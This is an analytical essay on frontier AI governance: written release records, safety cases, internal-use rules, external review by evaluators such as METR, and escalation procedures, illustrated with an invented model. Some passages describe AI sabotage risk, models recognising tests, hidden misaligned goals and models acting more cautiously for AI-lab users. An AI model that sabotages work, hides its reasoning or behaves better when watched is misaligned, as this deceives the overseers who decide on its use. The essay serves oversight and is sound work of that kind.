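OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, assigns oversight in the EU to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so they are unlikely to resist its decisions. The framework mentions legal and compliance reviews but names neither a monitoring executive nor an internal audit function. It is a public summary, and OpenAI may have arrangements it does not describe there.

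Accounts also conflict over who does the assessing at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whether assessors have their own team matters for independence as much as for expertise. In a separate team, they have a manager who can back them in an argument with a product team, which they lack if they work under the product team's manager.

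Google DeepMind's arrangement looks stronger on paper than OpenAI's, whose advisers can only recommend. Under the 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches one of the company's capability thresholds can go on general release only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. But the framework does not identify the members of these bodies, so outsiders can't tell whether they also run the products under review.

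All three companies have the expertise, but none names an executive outside research and product who can stop a launch alone. A bank supervisor would ask to meet someone with that authority.

### What the written decision must contain

Writing a decision down lets people who did not take part in it check it later. Measures 7.2, 7.6 and 10.1 of the EU Code set out what the written record contains, as does section 3 of Anthropic's policy. The main document under the Code, the Model Report, goes to the AI Office. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some redactions.

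| Element | EU Code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable | Risk that remains from each threat and overall, and whether the benefits justify it |
| Safety margin | Details of the margin | No requirement |
| Dissent | How the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it | Internal comments go to the decision-makers, the board and the Trust |
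| When the reasons would fail | Foreseeable conditions | No requirement, but plans for further monitoring |
| Renewal | At least every six months for the most capable models, sooner if something undermines the reasons | A new report every three to six months |
| Retention | Ten years after release for technical documents | No stated period |

The most useful entry is the list of conditions under which the reasons would fail. For example, a company that writes "our filters stop 95% of attacks" can tell its staff what to watch for by adding "and we will reopen this decision if they stop fewer." Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, after a serious incident or near miss, or if better tests cast doubt on the old ones. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

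OpenAI promises, in nearly the same words as the Code, to document its justification and the conditions that would undo it. Its promise on updates is looser. Under the Code, a company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) have not changed. Under its own framework, OpenAI can skip the update if the capabilities have not "materially" changed. A model that gains access to new tools or starts to behave differently might therefore need an update under the Code but not under that sentence of OpenAI's framework, although OpenAI separately lists increased risk from new integrations as a reason to update.

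Neither text handles dissent well. Anthropic at least makes sure directors see the internal comments, so a director who reads that three experts objected can ask why the company went ahead. The public does not see those comments. The Code does not require companies to record disagreement among staff, so a company could comply without mentioning that its own validators opposed the decision.

Measure 10.1 sets a ten-year retention period for technical documents, such as descriptions of the tests and safeguards. Companies must also keep track of their key decisions, but the measure does not state for how long, and they may wait to compile them until the AI Office asks. Someone who has to reconstruct a decision from old emails will tend to remember the reasons that turned out to be right. It is safer to record each decision on the day it is made and keep the record as long as the technical documents.

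Other developers could copy one feature of Anthropic's policy. When a risk report describes a safeguard, the company commits either to keep it in place or to track and report any deviation, so each report becomes a standard for the next one.

### A one-page record

The following record is for an imaginary model. It uses the invented figures from the earlier risk budget, in which five groups a year attempt a catastrophic biological attack and an unprotected model would add a risk of 4.5 in 10,000 a year.

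| Entry | Model K, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Scope | General release through the app and to programmers, with filter set 4. Excludes customers' own retraining and laboratory tools |
| Criterion | Added risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year. With a threefold safety margin, 0.33. Adopted 1 September 2026, before the final training run |
| Evidence | 60 independent, realistic attacks on the filters, none successful. At 95% confidence, fewer than 5% get through |
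| Result | 4.5 × 5% = 0.225 in 10,000 a year. Meets the criterion |
| Dissent | The lead validator considers 15 attempts a year plausible, which gives 0.675. Recommends release to vetted users only |
| Reply | The validator's figure is still below 1, and the margin exists for such errors. A second expert panel will estimate the number of attempts by 30 April |
| Reasons fail if | Any attack succeeds in the monthly repeat of the test; the new panel expects more than seven attempts a year; somebody steals the weights |
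| Decision | Approved on 15 February 2027 by a named executive. Release on 1 March |
| Renewal | By 1 September 2027, or before any change to the model or filters |
| Retention | Until at least 1 March 2037 |

The failure conditions follow from the risk calculation. A single success in 60 attacks would raise the upper bound on the filters' failure rate from about 5% to 7.7%, and the added risk to about 0.35 in 10,000, which is over the limit of 0.33. Eight attempts a year would also put the added risk over the limit. Staff do not have to debate whether such a result is serious, because the record already lists it as a failure.

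The dissent shows that the validator and the executive disagree about one number. The executive may be right to overrule the validator, but if there are 15 attempts a year, little margin is left in case the filters work less well than they did in the test. In May, anyone with access to the record can check whether the second panel reported and what the executive did in response. Readers cannot judge the quality of the 60 attacks from the page alone, so the full test report has to be attached.

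### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. It sets out every step leading to the result in the one-page record. The top claim for Model K would be that its release adds a risk of at most 0.33 in 10,000 a year. Four claims would support it: attackers can reach the model only through filtered channels, the filters stop at least 95% of attacks, at most seven groups a year will try, and the model makes success at most ten times more likely. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as channel logs for the first and the 60 attacks for the second. If a reviewer refutes any of the four, this argument for the top claim fails.

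*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that a developer can make for a model's safety. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it is able to do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Developers have relied mainly on the first argument, which gets weaker with every generation of models.

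Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI, though they report that a few developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have begun to use them for particular risks. Engineers developed the method for mature systems whose failure modes they largely understood. It is less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and it cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of. A well-organised argument may then do harm by giving people a false sense of safety.

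In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give a way to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The total risk depends on the chance that the argument itself is wrong:

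P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose Model K's safety case has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and that with such a flaw the added risk would be 20 in 10,000 a year. The total, again per 10,000, is

0.225 × 0.95 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.2

This total is above even the basic limit of 1, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possible flaw. Improving the filters enough to halve the 0.225 would reduce the total by only 9%, while halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it by about 40%. The inputs are guesses, but the pattern is general for very small risks, so having someone else check the argument is often more useful than making its estimate more precise.

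In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

The doubts apply more to some claims than to others. Engineers can break down a claim about filters or protection against theft into steps and test each one. A claim that a highly capable model will not deceive its developers is much harder to break down, and the model may recognise the tests. A developer can reasonably use safety cases for both kinds of claim, provided that for claims about deception it states how much of the argument rests on judgment and adds a larger safety margin.

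### Models in use before any report is due

Most of these documents are about release, but employees use new models well before then, often with fewer restrictions than customers. According to Ziosi and colleagues, far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about their release decisions, and some researchers suspect that many companies have no real procedure for it.

A case at OpenAI in August 2026 shows why the order matters. Over a few days, tests of an unreleased model called Astra showed large advances in hacking ability. OpenAI concluded one night that it could not rule out Critical, the highest level in its framework, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had confirmed the level by 1 September. The framework requires safeguards during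 development for a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. But OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models had access to tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), so the company had to extend the monitoring when it already had the model.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed publicly. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination after internal use begins, and Anthropic may keep using the model while it writes the analysis. The rule covers risks from misaligned behaviour and automated research, but not from weapons. Anthropic's next regular report must then explain how it decided to use the model internally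 and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

The EU Code has stricter rules for the decision but allows more time for the paperwork. Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue to develop or use a model, including internally, only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. During development, it must run lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses, such as a given amount of computing power or a wider group of users. The full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market, and the company must send the report to the AI Office by the day of release. If the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit most of the report up to 15 business days later. It must first submit an interim version with its reasons for going ahead, so the AI Office may receive the conclusion weeks before the evidence.

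Suppose employees start using Model K on 1 December, and on 14 January the company determines that it poses significantly greater risks of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's rule requires the public analysis by 13 February, after 74 days of use. The Code requires the report by the release date of 1 March, after 90 days of use, or by 22 March with the extension. Anthropic's 30-day period starts only if the company makes the determination, and the Code's deadline applies only if the company puts the model on the market.

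OpenAI's European framework has a similar limit. It covers models in external use, and internal use only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around its overseers. In September 2026 OpenAI went further, arguing publicly that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and external use.

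Those three stages would be sensible points for a written decision. A full report at each would be expensive, and a test of a half-trained model is soon out of date. But a record for internal use could be short, because it needs to cover only theft of the model and sabotage by it. It should be due before an event with a clear date, such as the first time employees outside the training team get access, or the first time the model can change the company's code. A deadline that depends on the company's own judgment of the risk gives staff a reason to put off that judgment.

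## Review by outside organisations

The public has to place a lot of trust in a developer that sets its own criteria, checks its own evidence and decides when its own deadlines begin. External review, which is validation by an organisation outside the company, reduces the trust required. In frontier AI the practice is only a few years old, and its terms still differ between reviews.

Three designs cover most of the options for outside review. Appendix 3.5 and Measure 3.5 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* require companies to let independent evaluators test their models. Section 3.6 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for reviewers who comment on the company's risk reports. METR, which has done most of the published reviews of these reports, set out its own approach in October 2026 in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It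 proposes that developers let METR analyse misbehaviour by models inside the company, whether internal AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

| | EU Code | Anthropic's policy | METR's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Test the model | Judge the risk report | Assess risks from AI inside the company |
| When | Before release, with two exceptions, and after it | When a report on a highly capable model is heavily redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | By agreement with the developer |
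| Who chooses | The company, which explains its choice to the AI Office | The company, with the Trust's approval | The developer and METR |
| Conflicts of interest | No financial, operational or management dependence | No financial interest or close personal relationship | No payment; METR discloses conflicts it cannot remove |
| Access | The model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and relevant data | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | Varies; similar to an employee's at Anthropic since October 2026 |
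| Publication | Evaluators control their findings, within limits on confidentiality | Free, except for confidential information | The company may redact non-public information, and METR may disclose that it did |
| Response to findings | The company tells the AI Office whether and how they affected its decision | No requirement | METR has no power to demand one |

### Procedure, model or argument

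An outside reviewer can check whether the company followed its own procedure, what the model can do, or whether the argument for accepting the risk is sound. For Model K, the imaginary model with the one-page record, a procedural reviewer would confirm that the company adopted its criterion before the final training run and that the second expert panel reported on time. A tester would try to get past the filters. Someone reviewing the argument would ask why the company expected only five groups a year to attempt an attack.

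Procedural review is the easiest kind to commission. An ordinary audit firm can do it because it requires little confidential information or knowledge of AI, and its questions usually have clear answers. Anthropic commissions a procedural review about once a year. However, a company can pass such a review and still have accepted a bad argument, because the review only checks whether the company followed its procedure.

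The EU Code requires outsiders to test the model but not to review the argument. Evaluators could confirm that Model K's filters stop 95% of attacks without seeing the estimate of how many attacks to expect, although an error in that estimate could reverse the decision. The developer sends the argument to the AI Office in its Model Report, but whether anyone outside the company examines it closely depends on the Office's staff.

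Anthropic's policy comes closest to validation as banks use the term. Its reviewers judge whether a risk report has enough information and strong reasoning, list the claims they disagree with, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They do not have to run tests, so they rely more on the company's own results than the EU's evaluators do.

### When review is compulsory

The EU Code normally requires external evaluation. A company can skip it for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. A company can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

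The Code does not specify how large this allowance should be, but its size can determine whether a model passes. Model K's added risk was 0.225 in 10,000 a year, below the limit of 0.33 set with a threefold safety margin. If the company had no outside evaluators and widened the margin to fivefold, the limit would be 0.20 and the model would fail.

A company could abuse the exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The Code partly guards against this by requiring evaluators to have adequate access, computing power, staff and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company also has to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office.

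Anthropic has to commission a full review only if two conditions hold. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The public version must also be so heavily redacted that readers cannot meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The second condition is reasonable, because outsiders can judge an unredacted report for themselves. The first leaves a large gap, because a model that could replace the specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon would not trigger a review unless it could also automate AI research.

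Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can declare a report significantly redacted, so a single executive who disagrees cannot prevent the outside review. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of any risk report, public or private. Anthropic has commissioned more reviews than the policy requires, but it can stop commissioning the voluntary ones.

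### Access to models, records and people

The EU Code lists the access evaluators may need, including to a model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who sees only the public version may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter hides it. The Code also bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. Otherwise, a developer could learn which questions evaluators ask and train the next model to answer them well.

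Auditors may need more than documents and model access. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors primarily need access to people. In his view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Staff can point to the ten documents that matter and explain why a team abandoned a test.

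In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Earlier that year, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which someone who only read a description of the system might easily have missed.

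Reviewers with deep access also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Developers have a legitimate reason to ask about a reviewer's security, and the EU Code requires reviewers to have adequate protection in order to qualify. But developers can also use this concern as an excuse to withhold evidence. Letting reviewers work on the developer's own computers removes most of the conflict between security and access, because the data need not leave those computers.

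### Who chooses the reviewers and who pays

All three designs let the developer choose its reviewers or refuse them. Anthropic has to consult its board and get the Trust's approval. This makes it harder to pick a lenient reviewer, although the Trust can only accept or reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes.

Neither the EU Code nor Anthropic's policy specifies who pays the reviewer. A reviewer that depends on developers' fees has a reason to please them, and Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of this arrangement and the alternatives in an appendix. One example of an unsuitable reviewer in Anthropic's policy is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. This excludes a small specialist firm with no other clients, but not a large consultancy, which may know less about AI.

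METR accepts no fees. It is funded by donations and declines any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But it does accept free access to models and credits for running them, which it uses for both research and evaluations. Of the 15 evaluation reports on METR's list, 12 came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models that METR evaluated without their developers' involvement. METR would keep its income if it fell out with both American companies, but it would lose much of what it evaluates.

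METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how such relationships affected its work. METR says it offered companies a "silent exit option", set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editing, but a silent exit can mislead readers, because published reports will make the industry look better than it is if companies can leave unannounced after bad results.

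Personal ties are harder to regulate than money. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who are related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company, and applies the same rule to their managers, but it does not mention friendship. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

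METR found fault with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has since given it more access. This is some evidence that METR can criticise the company in public, though outsiders cannot know what criticism it has held back. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, which is an important difference because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

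Developers could make their reviewers more independent without waiting for a law. They could pay for reviews through a common fund, let another body assign reviewers from an approved list, and change the reviewer every few years. Each change would lose some knowledge of the company's systems, so it would be better for the old and new reviewers' terms to overlap.

### Before or after the decision

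A review can prevent a mistake only if it comes before the decision. The EU Code makes external evaluation part of the full assessment that a company must complete before release, so the company has to plan ahead. If the company behind Model K needed 20 business days to find evaluators and gave them 20 more for testing, it would have to start by 21 December 2026, or earlier to allow for holidays, to have results for its decision on 15 February.

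Anthropic sends its risk report to external reviewers after its executives have approved it, and within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. It asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments may appear 37 days after the board received the report. By then, the models the report covers may have been in use for months. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

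Reviews done after release can draw on evidence from real use. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it took into account that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. This evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A developer could commission a short review before release, covering claims where an error could do serious harm, such as those about protection against theft, and a fuller review about two months later.

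The Code also provides for testing after release. Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable model version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, so that researchers they have never worked with can apply.

### Publishing the findings

Researchers who find a flaw in a product sometimes face lawsuits or lose their accounts. Under Measure 3.5, companies may not retaliate against evaluators by legal or technical means for testing a released model or publishing what they find. This protection applies as long as evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure and do not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats.

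That procedure may not let the company delay publication by more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. Those six weeks or so are usually enough to repair a filter before attackers read about the flaw. The Code's ban on retaliation applies only to testing after release. Evaluators who test a model before release have to rely on their contracts for protection, although the Code counts them as independent only if the company does not control their conclusions.

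Publication rights can vary even between the same two organisations, as METR's reviews of Anthropic show. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR published the review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the closer arrangement, but the older terms applied because METR had taken on the work earlier. Boero reports that Anthropic has no veto under the closer arrangement. Reviewers who know about a veto may soften their drafts even if it is never used.

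Some redactions are necessary because a full account of a biology test could help an attacker. Reviewers can tell readers whether the redactions are fair. Anthropic asks them to comment on what kind of material the company removed, whether its stated reasons hold, whether it balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the removed material bears on any disagreement. Under METR's approach, METR also has the right to disclose that a company made redactions and whether METR's findings depend significantly on them.

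This right became important in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and a table lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly confirms that METR has described every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers still cannot check the redacted evidence, but these disclosures show them how much they are taking on trust.

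Few developers would show outsiders anything sensitive without a right to redact, so Chiodo goes too far in saying that a company that reserves this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards argues more convincingly that redaction decisions will be political and commercial. Anthropic's chief executive has ruled out removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but the company still decides which information is proprietary, and unfavourable findings often depend on such information. A third party could settle disputes over redactions, but none of the three designs provides for one.

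### METR's reviews of two sabotage reports

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It examined nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model undermining safety research. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

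METR received a draft of Anthropic's report on 20 August and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 28 October. The review took ten weeks, more than twice the 30 days that Anthropic's policy now allows. METR read the unredacted report, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a capability threshold. It could also ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel.

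METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous tasks. It asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers so that anyone who knew of an error could object. To check the answers further, METR wanted to interview employees who had not read them. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but had completed only one interview by the time it published, which is weak support. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4.

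METR graded each of 16 claims separately on the strength of the reasoning and on whether the report gave enough information. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It found no problem serious enough to overturn the main conclusion. This format is more useful than a single verdict because readers can see which parts of the argument are weak.

METR disagreed with Anthropic on three significant points. It thought Opus 4 might have misaligned goals that did not show in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic had underestimated how far the model's ability to recognise tests could distort the results. It also found that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited, but that reason will not hold for much more capable models.

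The review also changed the report. A model's written reasoning is good evidence of its motives only if training has not taught it to make that reasoning look acceptable. Anthropic first said it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report. METR's earlier draft had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the remaining issues were new, so the drop in the totals understates how many problems Anthropic fixed.

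In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but was more critical of the argument. It found weak reasoning in several places and thought some supporting claims needed further analysis and experiments to back them up. METR disagreed most with Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests the model for harmful tendencies. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

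METR would have been less confident in its conclusion without the weeks of public use. This suggests that METR relied less on the report's own evidence than a reader might assume from its agreement with the report. Public use is also limited evidence about sabotage, since a few weeks without apparent incident cannot rule out a rare event or harm that takes months to appear.

Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR improved its method by publishing separate reviews of the February and March versions. It recommended the February review to readers. The uncorrected version is better evidence of whether a developer's internal validation works, because it shows how good the company's work was before outsiders helped.

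### Four levels of assurance

Two reviews can reach the same verdict but deserve very different confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels intended to show how much confidence a review deserves. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers in general, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

Model K's filter test shows why each level is harder to reach than the one before. A reviewer with little access reads the company's report that 60 attacks failed and trusts it, while a reviewer with more access repeats the attacks. To rule out deception, as the highest level requires, the reviewer must also establish that the tested model is the one customers use and that the company did not hide the results of other tests. This requires records that the company cannot alter unnoticed, and probably continuous access.

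METR's October 2025 review involved much more than reading a report, but it would probably not have caught a developer determined to deceive. Anthropic supplied the documents, answered the checklist and recruited the volunteers for interviews. This dependence on the company's data is a good reason not to treat such reviews as proof of honesty. They are better at catching mistakes by a company that answers in good faith, as the correction about training pressure shows. Embedded evaluators can reduce the dependence if they choose which records to open and whom to question.

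If reviewers stated the level of assurance at the top of each report, where METR already states its access and redaction terms, readers would not have to work it out from an appendix. A common scale for assurance levels would let readers compare reviewers, and would make it harder for a company to advertise a brief reading of its report as an audit.

### What the company does with the findings

None of the three designs obliges a developer to follow a reviewer's advice. The EU Code requires the developer to tell the AI Office whether and how external evaluators influenced its decision, and to attach any available reports. Anthropic's reviewers make recommendations, but section 3.6 does not require the company to respond to them.

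Under the 2011 US guidance, serious findings by a bank's own validators would normally keep a model out of use. A developer could likewise give its external reviewers a veto over release. The developer could not then ignore their findings, but it would have a much stronger reason to choose lenient reviewers. Private reviewers would also be deciding how much risk the public should bear, with no more of a mandate than the developer has, so a veto is better suited to a public regulator.

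A workable minimum would be for the developer to reply in writing to each significant finding, either accepting it and setting a date for the fix or rejecting it and giving reasons. The reviewer would check at the next review whether the fixes had been made. For the most serious findings, the developer could commit in advance to hold back wider release until it had replied. The developer would still make the decision, but it would find good advice harder to ignore.

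### Scarce reviewers and unsettled methods

Few people can do this work, and most of them could earn more at the companies they would review. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. A six-person team cannot provide a counterpart for every role at a frontier developer.

By a rough calculation, about 15 full-time teams could do all the external evaluations needed each year. This assumes that ten companies each release four models a year that need external evaluation, and that a separate team spends 20 business days on each of the Code's four specified risks. That makes 160 evaluations, and a team that works 220 days a year can do 11. The industry could easily afford this, but finding the people is harder, particularly for biology, where evaluators need to understand both weapons and language models.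 Reviewing whole companies would take many more people.

If developers make lasting commitments to outside review, demand should attract new reviewers. Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Shared terms would also save time, because each new reviewer would not have to negotiate them from scratch. METR (2025) contributed to AEF-1, a standard that sets such terms for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

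More reviewers will not help much if nobody knows how to measure the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra values outside verification but worries that the science is not yet ready for it. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Financial auditors, by contrast, work with accounting rules that already define profit and debt.

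The methods can also go out of date as models change. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. An evaluator based at the developer's offices could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not.

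Chiodo recommends observing models when they do not detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so reviewers need samples of real use as well as tests.

Cotra's objection applies most strongly to a reviewer who certifies that a model is safe, and less to one who checks a developer's claims one at a time, as METR did, and identifies those the evidence does not support. This second kind of reviewer can find a missing test or an unexplained assumption without an established way to measure total risk. If the methods cannot settle a claim, the reviewer can say so, and the developer should then treat the claim as unproven when applying its acceptance criteria.

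## Escalating a problem, and restricting or suspending a model

People who find a fault in a model usually can't restrict it themselves, so they have to report it to someone who can. Shortly before a launch, that person may be busy, hard to identify or reluctant to listen. An escalation procedure sets out which events staff must report, to whom and how soon, and what happens to the model in the meantime. It also has to restrict what the recipient may do, because managers can respond as they often did at JPMorgan, where they raised limits that had been breached.

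### The parts of an escalation procedure

An escalation trigger is an event or measurement that requires staff to refer a problem to a named person with more authority. The table gives rules for four common triggers at the company that developed Model K, the imaginary model with the one-page record. The deadlines are invented.

| Trigger | Who must hear, and how soon | Limit in the meantime | Test for resuming |
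|---|---|---|---|
| A new version reaches a capability threshold | Chief risk officer, 24 hours | No release and no new internal users | A new assessment meets the criterion, and validators agree that the evidence supports it |
| A filter is off, or someone gets past it | Safeguards manager on duty, 1 hour | Close the affected channel | The filter withstands 60 new attacks, and someone outside the repair team checks it on live traffic |
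| The model causes or nearly causes serious harm | Chief risk officer, 4 hours | Remove the tools or access the model used | Staff know the cause, have tested the fix and have told the people affected |
| A validator objects in writing | Chief risk officer, 2 working days | Hold the launch | The validator accepts the reply, or the board's risk committee overrules the objection in writing |

Each recipient needs a deputy, because problems also arise at night and during holidays. The clock for the deadline should start when anyone in the company first sees the evidence. If it started only once the problem was confirmed, staff could postpone the deadline by investigating for longer.

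The interim limits should apply automatically, so that an executive has to justify lifting them. For the same reason, stopping use of a model should take less authority than resuming it. The manager on duty can close a channel at any hour without asking permission, but only the chief risk officer can reopen it. Until a breach is resolved, nobody should be able to change the threshold that was crossed.

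This procedure will produce false alarms, and a company that never has one has probably set its triggers too high. A manager who loses a bonus for closing a channel by mistake will hesitate to close one the next time.

### Working out a deadline from the risk limit

A developer with a numerical criterion can calculate how long it may leave a fault in place. With working filters, Model K adds a risk of 0.225 in 10,000 a year, and without them 4.5 in 10,000. Suppose the filters fail completely for *t* days in a year, and attempts to misuse the model are spread evenly over the year. The added risk for that year, per 10,000, is

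0.225 × (365 − *t*)/365 + 4.5 × *t*/365

To stay within the limit of 0.33, which includes the safety margin, *t* can be at most about 9 days. The basic limit of 1 allows about 66 days.

Those nine days have to cover the whole period from failure to repair, including the time before anyone notices. Model K's record provides for monthly attacks on the filters, so a complete failure could go unnoticed for a month. The company therefore also needs a simple daily check, in which a program uses every channel to send a request that the filter should block. The company can then use the monthly attacks to look for subtler weaknesses.

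The company has less time to respond if attackers learn of the failure and hurry to exploit it, and more if few people can reach the faulty channel.

### Seven responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | There are warning signs, but the risk still meets the criterion | Staff time and users' privacy |
| Limits on use | The danger comes from a particular subject or tool | Legitimate work that the limits block |
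| Vetted users only | An ability is dangerous in the wrong hands but valuable to some users | Exclusion of most users, and the work of vetting |
| Delayed release | More testing or better safeguards could settle the matter | Lost sales and benefits |
| Suspension | The company does not know how far a fault extends | Interruption for everyone who relies on the model |
| Withdrawal | No available fix would make the risk acceptable | Permanent loss of the product |
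| Pause in training | The danger comes from developing or possessing a more capable model | Idle computers and lost ground to competitors |

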